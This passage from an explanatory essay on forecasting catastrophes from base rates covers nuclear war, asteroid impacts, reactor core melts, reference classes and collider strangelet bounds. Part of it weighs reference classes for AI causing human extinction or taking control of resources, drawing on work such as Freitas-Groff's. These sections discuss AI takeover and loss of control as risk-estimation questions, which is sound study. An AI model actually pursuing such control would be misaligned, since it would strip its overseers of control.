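| First-year chance of 1 in 50 | 2% | 0.8% | 43% | 38% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 8% | 93% |

The last column tests the priors themselves. The quiet years favour a prior with a first-year chance of 1 in 50 over Laplace's by about 31 to 1, which is a good reason to drop Laplace's. But they favour 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 50 by only about 2.5 to 1, so the record is little help in choosing between these two more reasonable priors, even though they give very different forecasts for the century.

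A forecaster who treats the yearly figure as a known, fixed chance can overestimate the risk over longer periods. If the chance were fixed at 1/83 every year, the chance of war within a century would be 70%. Laplace's rule gives 55% because each further quiet year would lower the estimate. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* makes this point about people who turn an expert's figure for next year into one for the next hundred. In its more realistic example, assuming a fixed yearly chance gives a 76% chance of nuclear war, while a model that lowers its estimate after each quiet year gives 57%.

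None of this helps much if the risk itself changes. Nuclear war is a hazard that persists from year to year, so it makes some sense to speak of an average rate. A commenter on the coin-flip post observes that AI is mostly a "step risk", one that comes with a transition rather than with the passing of time. For such a risk, the estimate from Laplace's rule depends heavily on the start date. Counting from the 1956 workshop that founded the field of AI gives 70 years without a catastrophe and a 1.4% chance of one next year, while counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives about four years and 17%. Neither figure accounts for what AI systems will be able to do next year, and on most views the danger depends on that.

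Forecasters often mix methods. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters, and estimated the annual risk at about 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between those two countries. The first figure is close to Laplace's, but the agreement is only weak confirmation, since some of the experts and forecasters had probably considered the same decades without nuclear war.

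### Extending a curve from small events to large ones

Some events that people have never experienced have smaller versions that happen fairly often, and a forecaster can try to estimate the rate of the large ones by extending the trend from the small ones. Asteroid impacts are the best example. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists estimates that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across about once in 6 million years. Impacts therefore become 12 times rarer when the width is five times greater. If the same relation holds for larger asteroids, doubling the width makes impacts about 2.9 times rarer, and an asteroid 10 km across, like the one that made the Chicxulub crater 66 million years ago, would hit the Earth roughly once in 17 million years.

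Astronomers have more than two points to support the general shape of the curve. They can count small objects burning up in the atmosphere, craters on the Moon, and asteroids still in orbit. They also know that a large asteroid obeys the same laws of motion as a small one and reaches the Earth in the same way.

Astronomers can improve on the base rate by tracking individual asteroids. Asteroids of 1 km or more hit Earth once in 500,000 years on average, which gives a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have now worked out the paths of 95% of them. If none of those is going to hit Earth, only the other 5% matter, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) quotes an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century.

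The curve gives the frequency of impacts, but people still have to decide which impacts would be catastrophes. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one researcher who would treat asteroids as small as 100 metres as potential global catastrophes, and others who think some people would survive another Chicxulub impact. For volcanoes, even the frequency is in doubt. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two published estimates for eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, one every 1.1 million years and one every 17,000 years, which differ by a factor of 65.

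When there is less physics to rely on, a forecaster has to assume a curve for how frequency falls as severity rises. Suppose that outbreaks of some disease kill at least 1 million people once in 10 years and at least 2 million once in 20 years. If the curve is a power law, each doubling of the death toll halves the frequency, and an outbreak that kills at least 100 million comes once in 1,000 years. If it is exponential, each additional million deaths halves the frequency, and the same outbreak comes once in about 6 × 10³⁰ years. Both curves fit the two observations. According to Beard and colleagues, researchers have assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks and an exponential for deaths from influenza pandemics. Beard and colleagues also cite a researcher on severe solar storms who compared his estimate with a colleague's and concluded that the probability could be anywhere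 from extremely low to surprisingly high.

Extrapolation fails when the largest events have a different cause from the earlier ones. The heaviest bomb ever dropped before August 1945 weighed about 10 tons. A statistician with a complete record of the war's bombs might have predicted one of 15 or 20 tons. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT, because it worked by nuclear fission. Even a longer record of chemical explosives would have contained no information about fission.

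A milder version of this failure can occur within one technology. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) fits a power law to the costs of nuclear accidents, then fits a second version with a separate regime for losses above $1.1 billion. This regime represents "dragon kings", extreme events that do not belong to the same population as the smaller ones. Of the accidents that cost more than $1.1 billion, about 8% would cost more than $110 billion under the single power law, and about 16% would with the separate regime. The separate regime matters most for catastrophes, but there is little data for estimating it because very large accidents are rare.

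### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

Some very large events have happened often enough to count. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, took Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and cases of forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, a rate of about 2% a year, and all of them were wars, famines or epidemics.

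This measured rate is rough because it is based on only 11 events. Chance could produce that count from a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 4% a year. The recorded rate also rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects that historians recorded more of what happened in those periods. But he also notes that the world has been unusually calm since about 1960.

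One estimate puts the rate of events that kill at least 10% of humanity at about 0.2% a year, which means a 5% chance in the next 25 years. This figure depends on a curve in which the frequency of catastrophes above the 1% threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so events ten times as deadly happen about a tenth as often. A rate of 0.2% implies about one such event since 1500, which is too few to estimate a rate from with much confidence.

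Steinhardt does not extend the curve to extinction, and it can't be right that far. If it continued to 100%, humanity would go extinct at a rate of 0.02% a year, or once in 5,000 years. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so our ancestors would have had to escape about 40 expected extinctions. The chance of that is e⁻⁴⁰, which is practically zero. The curve also doesn't match the record of small events. It predicts an event that kills 0.1% of humanity about every 5 years, but Steinhardt found one about every 12 years. Historians may have missed many small events, or the true curve may have a different shape that bends down at both ends.

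Steinhardt expects AI to add another 10% to the 5% risk for the next 25 years. The 10% is his judgement, based on features that AI shares with past causes of catastrophe, such as the ability to copy itself, rather than a result of the count. Technological disasters hardly figure in the count, because those he looked at had killed far fewer people than the wars, famines and epidemics.

### The bound on natural extinction

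The survival of the human species is also a record with zero events, and a very long one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use it to limit the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. If that chance is μ, humanity survives t years with probability

P(survival) = e^(−μt)

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" calculates how high the annual extinction rate, μ, could be before 200,000 years of survival would become incredible. At 1 in 14,000 a year, our ancestors would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If we rule out only rates that give a survival chance below one in ten, the upper bound is 1 in 87,000. The rule of three sets that threshold at 5% and gives a bound of about 1 in 67,000. If the record starts with the first members of the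 genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, the one-in-ten bound becomes 1 in 870,000.

Such a bound could be biased because only survivors can calculate it, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that the bias is small under plausible assumptions. The extinction rates of other species also provide a check. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year for a typical species.

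The bound covers only dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over those 200,000 years. A man's good health at 60 shows that his ordinary habits are fairly safe, but it is no evidence about the motorcycle he bought last week. Bounding the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons in the same way would mean counting only the 81 years since 1945. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3.7% a year, about 2,500 times weaker than the one for natural causes. The method gives no bound for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

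Even natural dangers may have changed. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the criticism that the bound ignores how the old dangers interact with modern civilization's fragile systems. This is a sound objection to calling natural risks negligible today, but the bound still shows how much these interactions would have to increase the danger to produce a given level of risk. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year must think that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14.

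Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones. They note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times their highest bound on natural risk. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares a limit based on 200,000 years of evidence with a figure based on two guesses, Kennedy's impression of the odds and the supposed 0.1%. The paper itself says that estimates of human-made risks depend much more on speculation.

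### Checking modelled rates against reactors

For a technology with no accidents to count, analysts can multiply the known rates of an accident's separate steps, as in the reactor studies that Weinberg distrusted. The results can vary enormously. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a global pandemic through a laboratory infection. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Nobody can say from experience which was closer. Nuclear power is one of the few technologies for which analysts published modelled rates of severe accidents and such accidents then happened.

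At Rasmussen's rate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, from the 1975 study also known as WASH-1400, the world's experience up to January 2026 should have produced about one. How many there were depends on who is counting:

| What the count includes | Core melts per reactor-year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as one accident each, to January 2026 | 1 in 6,850 | 2.9 times as many |
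| The same accidents with Fukushima's three reactors as three, to 2014 | 1 in 3,219 | 6.2 times as many |
| Ten core-melt events, with Fukushima as one, to 2021 | 1 in 1,900 | 10.5 times as many |

The count of ten comes from Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, which includes any event that damaged a reactor core. Rose and Sweeting (2016) got 1 in 3,704, but had to use lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic because the IAEA doesn't publish one. The estimate depends just as much on what counts as an accident. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) gives a 14% chance that five randomly chosen years would include an accident at level 7, the highest on the international scale, and a 67% chance that they would include one at level 4 or above.

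These choices determine whether the 1975 estimate looks unlucky or plainly wrong. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents by now, so three accidents would not be strong evidence against the estimate. The chance of ten or more by 2021 would be less than one in 10 million. A defender of the study could reply that Chernobyl and various early designs should be excluded from the test.

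Old accidents may also be a poor guide to new plants if reactors have become safer. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, tested this and concluded with very high confidence that the record rules out the industry's modelled rates, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions to any reasonable extent. Rose and Sweeting looked for signs that the industry had learned from its accidents and found little or none, depending on the list they used. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a handful of core melts is too few to reliably detect even a halving of the rate. They forecast that more than one core melt might occur somewhere in the following decade. Their figure still implied about a 30% chance of none, so a decade without one would not have refuted the forecast.

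Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, tried to get around the small numbers. They compared the models with 99 events at nuclear facilities that had killed someone or done more than $50,000 of damage. The costs followed a power law:

P(loss ≥ S) = C / S^0.7

Under this law, a loss ten times as large is about a fifth as frequent, so each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as much total damage as the step before. The modelled frequencies fell much faster as losses grew, and for events costing more than $1 billion they were too low by a factor of about 100. The 1975 modelled rate of core melts was too low by a factor of 3 to 10, depending on how melts are counted, so the models seem to have done worst on the most expensive accidents.

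Sornette and colleagues suggest that this happens because failures cascade. In a simple version of their model, each stage of an accident has a 1 in 5 chance of leading to another stage that costs ten times as much. This alone produces a power law with an exponent of 0.7. The model also fits what happened after Chernobyl, when the rate of incidents fell by about 70% but the proportion of incidents that became very costly did not noticeably change. Operators had become better at preventing the first failure, but apparently not at stopping it from growing.

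The standard models barely accounted for cascades. They treated each reactor as a single unit in a mostly closed system. According to *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021), they also assumed that the events that start an accident occur independently of the state of the reactor's protections. At Fukushima, the failures had a shared cause, like those of the two pumps on one cable. The earthquake cut the power lines to the plant, and its tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and left three reactors without cooling.

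## Which past cases should count?

Dropping Chernobyl from a list of only three core melts lowers the estimated rate by a third. For advanced AI, the choice of cases matters far more. Suppose someone asks whether AI much more capable than humans would make humanity extinct within 50 years of its arrival. If such AI counts as one more new technology, the record is reassuring, because no technology has ever caused human extinction. If its arrival counts as an industrial transformation, like the spread of steam power, the record again shows no human extinction, but it does show huge changes in how people live. If it counts as an encounter between a more capable species and less capable ones, the record is grim, since about half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If the relevant cases are simply mammal species, their extinction rate of 1 in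 560,000 a year gives a chance of about 1 in 11,000 over 50 years.

Each of these descriptions fits AI in some respect, yet the rates they give range from zero to one half. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, the outcome's rate differs between them, and the data don't determine which class is the right one.

The English logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. He imagined that nine out of ten English people who stay in Madeira suffer for it, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) who go there benefit. A consumptive Englishman couldn't tell from these two figures alone whether he should go. Both can be true at once, and if consumptive English visitors are rare, the share of them who benefit could be anything from none to all.

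Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible, but the Englishman belongs to two such classes and neither contains the other, so only figures on consumptive English visitors would settle his case. For AI, the narrowest class is superhuman AIs, and there are none.

Treating probability as a degree of belief doesn't remove the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it affects every serious account of probability, including those not based on frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that reinterpreting probability doesn't solve the problem, because people still have to work out which facts should constrain their beliefs.

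An insurer can get round the problem in practice because it makes thousands of predictions a year and can check which way of grouping its customers best predicts their claims. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, predicting many cases at once reduces the problem, but statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case. Extinction by AI is an individual case, so by this argument those tools can't settle which past cases should count.

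### Why the outside view earned its reputation

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was helping to write a curriculum on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. Each team member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curricula how similar teams had fared. He realised that about 40% had given up, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He thought this team had slightly fewer resources than most. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

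The estimates of 18 to 30 months came from an inside view, which is based on the plans and details of the case at hand. The expert's memories of other teams supplied an outside view, which is based on the outcomes of similar cases. He had known about those teams without connecting them to his own. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that this is typical, because decision-makers tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

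One story is weak evidence, but large construction projects show the same pattern. Flyvbjerg (2006) reports in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that, after inflation, railways cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Railways also attracted about half as many passengers as forecast. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. If planners had merely lacked good data, the forecasts would have improved as methods did, and some of the errors would have gone the other way. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want their projects approved.

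A reference class can correct a bias that stays the same. To budget for a new railway, a planner finds the percentage overrun that 80% of past railways did not exceed and adds it to the estimate. If the new line is like the old ones, it then has about a 20% chance of going over budget. Planners first used this method in 2004 for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, where it gave a figure of £400 million, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013).

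The record of overruns shows how badly the usual approach did, but it does not directly test reference class forecasting, because none of the several hundred forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed used that method. Still, an error that has lasted 70 years will probably continue, so it is reasonable to expect the correction to help.

Flyvbjerg wants a reference class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough that its members are comparable. Railways meet this standard because many projects have been finished, everyone can measure the outcome in the same way, and the pressures on planners have hardly changed. Results also come in within a few years, so a forecaster can notice if the class stops giving good predictions. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) still says that choosing a class "involves both art and science". Flyvbjerg accepts that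 the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent.

Even a large class with good records can be a poor guide to extremes. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 23 types of project. According to Percival's summary in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, only about 41% of 5,360 information technology projects went over budget, a smaller share than for most types. But 18% went over by more than half, and those overruns averaged 453%. The overruns follow a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, so the average never settles as more cases are added, because eventually one enormous overrun outweighs all the earlier ones. The costs of nuclear accidents, with an exponent of 0.7, have the same property. Such records give some guide to a typical case, but claims about catastrophe concern the worst case, which they predict badly.

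### Reference classes for AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to apply the outside view to artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI with broad abilities that exceed those of humans. He estimated the chance that it would cause human extinction, and separately the share of humanity's available resources that it would come to control. He describes the exercise as rough and its results as a starting point. These are his figures for extinction within 50 years from four of his classes:

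| Reference class | What he estimated | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
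| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the class of species, followed by the known threats. The class of species covers very different encounters. Soon after humans arrived, 67% of megafauna genera (groups of related species) disappeared. Island birds' risk of extinction did not rise when people introduced a plant-eating mammal, but each introduced mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

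He also had to decide how unusual humans are. Humans may have wiped out half of the megafauna species, but the other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knows they haven't wiped out any species. He therefore also divides the 50% figure for humans among all eight species of great ape, which gives 6.25%, or among about 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%. Someone who fears AI because it would surpass every existing mind will compare it with humans alone, while someone who thinks human dominance was a fluke will prefer to divide. So even within the chosen reference class, deciding which species to count can change the answer by a factor of about 450.

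The class of inventions has a similar weakness. No invention has caused human extinction, and Freitas-Groff uses the Jeffreys prior, so his result depends only on how many inventions he counts. Counting nine broad kinds of threatening invention gives a chance of 5%, while dividing the same history into 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%. The estimate of the danger from AI therefore depends partly on whether nuclear weapons count as one invention or several, which has little to do with how dangerous AI is.

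### How the average changes the answer

The table has two columns of means because Freitas-Groff combined his figures in two ways. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean multiplies n figures together and takes the nth root. He applies the geometric mean to odds rather than probabilities, which makes little difference when the probabilities are small. In both means, he gives some figures more weight than others.

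For species extinctions, the arithmetic mean of the estimates is about 13 times the geometric mean. For the share of resources that a newly dominant species controls, it is about 425 times the geometric mean (5.99% versus 0.0141%). The same estimates can therefore produce an alarming or a reassuring figure, depending on which mean is used.

To see why, suppose one class gives a risk of 10% and another gives 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. If the lower figure falls to 0.00001%, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean drops to about 0.01%. The arithmetic mean therefore depends largely on the highest figures, while a very low figure can lower the geometric mean as far as a very high one can raise it. Freitas-Groff's estimates for resources range from 50% to less than one in 10 billion.

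Zeros cause a further difficulty, because a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next lowest figure. This is a common repair, but it makes the result depend partly on how low that figure is.

The right mean depends on why the figures differ. If someone thinks there is an even chance that the true risk is 10% or 0.001%, probability theory gives 5%, which is the arithmetic mean. If several forecasters have each estimated the same risk from their own information, the geometric mean of their odds is a reasonable way to pool them. Reference classes look more like the first case, where we don't know which rate applies, so the arithmetic mean seems better for extinction. It is also better for resources, because an expected share is by definition an arithmetic mean.

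Freitas-Groff reports an arithmetic mean of 3.75% and a geometric mean of 0.032% across all his extinction classes, so the choice of average alone changes the overall answer more than a hundredfold. At least one of his entries must be a mistake, because he gives a geometric mean of 0.139% and a maximum of 0.104% for deaths caused by current AI systems, and an average can't exceed the largest figure in it. This hardly affects his conclusions, because he considers that class uninformative about extinction.

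His most distinctive result is that AI is much more likely to control a large part of the world's resources than to cause human extinction. His average estimate of the share it would control is about 16% to 26%. But in the class he trusts most, newly capable species, the arithmetic means for the two outcomes are close, at 5.99% for resources and 6.69% for extinction. The gap in his overall result comes from classes he trusts less, such as the share of wealth that governments and corporations hold and forecasts of how much work AI will automate. AI control of resources would also not necessarily be a catastrophe, since people might still decide what the AI does with them.

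### Does AI belong in any class?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that there is no usable reference class for extinction by AI. They place predictions on a spectrum. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's risk of an accident might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to predict. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared this with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction by AI far harder to predict than that case, though they say the difference is one of degree.

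In particular, they reject animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. In their view, the main uncertainties are whether anyone will develop a superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and none of these cases is evidence about either. This is a strong objection to estimating the overall risk from any row of the table, because the extinction of the mammoths, for example, is no evidence about how well AI developers can control what they build.

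But the mammoths may still be relevant to a later step. If people have already lost control of something far more capable than they are, how weaker species fared against stronger ones is at least weak evidence about what happens next. Product recalls are relevant to whether companies release faulty systems, though not to whether a fault would kill everyone. The objection applies much less to using a separate class of past cases for each step than to using one class for the whole question.

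Narayanan and Kapoor also ask what a government may use to justify a costly policy. They think a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An estimate that ranges from 0.03% to 4% may fail that standard but still help someone choose a research topic. Their conclusion applies to reassuring estimates too. If no reference class is usable, nobody can argue that the risk is low because new technologies have never wiped out humanity.

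From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* bases an optimistic forecast for AI on past scientific and industrial revolutions. It argues that each began with rapid innovation and ended in diminishing returns, long before anything like superintelligence, so AI should slow down too. A reader replied that *Homo sapiens* was smarter than the other hominids (our extinct relatives) and exterminated them all, and asked why that was not evidence. This overstated the case, since on one reading of the fossil record, the Neanderthals may be the only one of some 18 species in our genus that died out because of us. But the question was fair, because the essay had not explained why revolutions were a better comparison than rival species.

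Both sides can also dismiss an unwelcome class of past cases by saying that AI is different. In 2026 one critic accused people who fear AI of doing this systematically. According to the critic, when someone points out that rulers have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any human population. When someone points out that neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly pursue one goal, they reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find something to optimise. When someone points out that no company has fired its programmers and spent the money on computing power instead, they reply that a smarter system would get round whatever is holding back progress now. In the critic's view, no past case can ever count against their claim, because they can always imagine an AI too different for the comparison to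 apply.

This complaint is fair against anyone who decides how AI differs only after hearing the comparison. The critic adds that historians with full archives still can't agree on what ended slavery, so people who reason from general principles about an unprecedented machine should expect to do worse. That is a reason to be modest about every forecast of AI, including that it will turn out like earlier technologies.

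Some differences justify excluding a new technology from a class of past cases. The atomic bomb did not belong with chemical bombs, and physicists could calculate roughly how much the difference mattered and test the result in the desert before the attack on Hiroshima. Someone who defends exempting AI can likewise start from a known difference in how the technologies work. They can argue that television and the telephone never automated all intellectual work because they had no means of doing so, whereas AI has an obvious one.

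For extinction, people can name relevant differences but can't yet calculate their effects. Freitas-Groff points out that an asteroid has no goals and that killing every last human by accident is hard, so an AI that pursued its own goals might be more dangerous than the threats in his table. People can only guess how much more dangerous, but they can state their guess. Someone who starts from 0.6% for a threatening invention and thinks that having goals multiplies the odds by 10 arrives at about 6%, and others can then dispute the 10. Simply declaring that AI is different gives them no estimate to dispute, and it also removes the support that the extinct megafauna might have given to the warning.

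### Choosing a class fairly

Freitas-Groff discusses the worry that debates about which past cases count turn into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with the reference class it prefers. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to get a high or a low estimate. In his results, the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

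It helps to choose the class of past cases before knowing its rate. This is possible only for narrower questions, because everyone already knows the facts about the broadest classes, such as that no technology has killed everyone and that mammoths are extinct. Suppose two people disagree about whether governments would restrict a dangerous AI in time. They could agree to look at every technology that has killed at least 100 people in a single accident since 1900, and then have someone else find out how often governments imposed strict limits within five years. Neither is likely to know the answer beforehand, so neither can choose the class to suit it. If one of them later decides that an accident shouldn't count, they should report the rate with and without it.

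The cases in a class should also share the causes that matter. Railways make a good class because optimism and competition for funds have affected nearly all of them. The comparison with species is weaker, because disease, hunting and overharvesting might play no part in a catastrophe caused by AI. Freitas-Groff answers that these are all ways a species expands without regard for its neighbours, and that an AI might do the same. That may be true, but such a general description also covers the plant-eating mammals that harmed no island birds. A narrower description, such as a newcomer that needs the same resources as its neighbours and can outcompete them everywhere, would exclude those mammals but leave fewer cases to count.

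Several classes will usually remain plausible, so forecasters should publish the rate for each and the weights they used. With the arithmetic means in the table, a weight of 30% on the class of species and 70% on the known threats gives a risk estimate of about 2%. Lowering the weight on species to 10% gives an estimate of about 0.7%. In both cases nearly all of the risk comes from the class of species, so a reader who rejects that class can see that almost no risk remains.

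The table also shows which forecasts need other evidence. An estimate of 95% for the risk of extinction is higher than even the 67% of megafauna genera that disappeared. An estimate of one in a million is below the lowest mean in the table, the geometric mean of about 3.7 in a million for known threats. Either estimate could be right, but the forecaster would need reasons that come from AI itself rather than from these classes.

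## What does our survival so far prove?

The past cases that people compare with extinction by AI resemble it only loosely. Fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth can be compared much more closely with the past, because similar collisions have happened in nature for billions of years. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei.

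Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, who wrote *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* at Brookhaven's request, give four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last for at least a short time, and a collision between heavy nuclei would have to be able to make such a lump. The lump would also need a negative charge, so that it attracted the positively charged nuclei around it. It could then absorb them, sink to the centre of the Earth and grow until it had turned the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. Jaffe and colleagues considered each condition unlikely, but they also looked for evidence that depended less on theory, because physicists understand strange matter poorly.

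### From the Moon to the stars

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, including heavy nuclei, and the Moon has no atmosphere to stop them. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that iron nuclei have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies that an older Brookhaven accelerator could reach. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If each RHIC collision were as dangerous as one on the Moon, the Moon's survival would make a disaster at RHIC extremely improbable.

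However, the products of the two kinds of collision can move at very different speeds. In a collider, two nuclei of equal energy meet head-on, so whatever they make can be almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and the products fly onwards at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet made there might break up against other nuclei before it slowed down enough to start growing, while one made at RHIC might survive.

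To avoid this problem, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in open space. Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous strangelet. From the measured flow of cosmic rays, Dar and colleagues estimated that such collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy over 10 billion years. The gas that forms a star like the Sun fills about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so the star would start with an average of 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A strangelet would consume the star from within and release enough energy to resemble a supernova, the explosion of a dying star. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so it would lose

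(2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶ × p) / 10¹⁰ years = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year

Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy. Dar and colleagues argued that strangelets could not be adding even half as many again without upsetting what astronomers know about supernovae. The loss must therefore be below 2.5 × 10⁻³ stars a year, which makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹. Over RHIC's planned ten-year life, the risk is then at most

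2 × 10¹¹ collisions × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁸

or one in 50 million. If strangelets consumed stars very slowly, they would not cause visible explosions, but they would make galaxies brighter. On the most pessimistic assumptions about this slow process, the bound rises to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The argument gets weaker as colliders get more powerful, because fewer natural collisions happen at higher energies. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory, was to collide lead nuclei with about 30 times the beam energy. If strangelets appear only at that energy, the bound on the risk is about 53,000 times weaker, or roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years. Dar and colleagues recommended finding better limits for that case, or relying more on theory.

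Most feared technologies have no natural equivalent that we could count in this way. Volcanic eruptions are a partial equivalent for the cooling that a nuclear war might cause, but nothing in the history of the Moon and stars is comparable to an engineered virus or an AI.

### The theory inside the evidence

The bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ depends both on observation and on assumptions about a substance that nobody has seen. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000), a physicist at Cambridge, looked for ways those assumptions could fail. Kent wrote as a devil's advocate and did not claim that the risk was large.

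One assumption is that a strangelet survives collisions with other nuclei if it moves at less than a tenth of the speed of light. The bound depends on the cube of this maximum speed, so if the true maximum were a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound would be 1,000 times weaker, at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Another assumption is that strangelets last long enough to end up in a star. If they lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years, one made at RHIC could still destroy the Earth, but almost none made in space would reach a star. Strangelets in space would also meet mostly hydrogen, while those at RHIC would meet heavier nuclei. If hydrogen made them harmless and heavier nuclei did not, the stars would survive even if strangelets made at RHIC were dangerous.

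The argument from the Moon has a similar gap. Jaffe and colleagues got a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ by treating collisions between iron nuclei as equivalent to RHIC's collisions between gold nuclei. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei count, the Moon provides no useful bound.

Jaffe and colleagues accept that special assumptions of this kind can remove both bounds, but they reply that such assumptions would not make RHIC any more likely to produce a strangelet, and that theory rules out a disaster anyway. This is reasonable, because some of the assumptions are very implausible. One is that strangelets stop growing just before they reach the mass of the Earth, so that stars survive with small strange cores. Dar and colleagues calculated that this would require the constants of the theory to have the right values to about one part in 10⁴⁹. But the reply also means that the safety case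 rests mainly on theory, and less on the survival of the Moon and stars.

### What a ceiling can and cannot reassure us about

Kent (2003) stresses in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that 2 × 10⁻⁸ is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. If the risk were higher, astronomers should have noticed something. The true risk may be far lower, and is zero if current theory is right.

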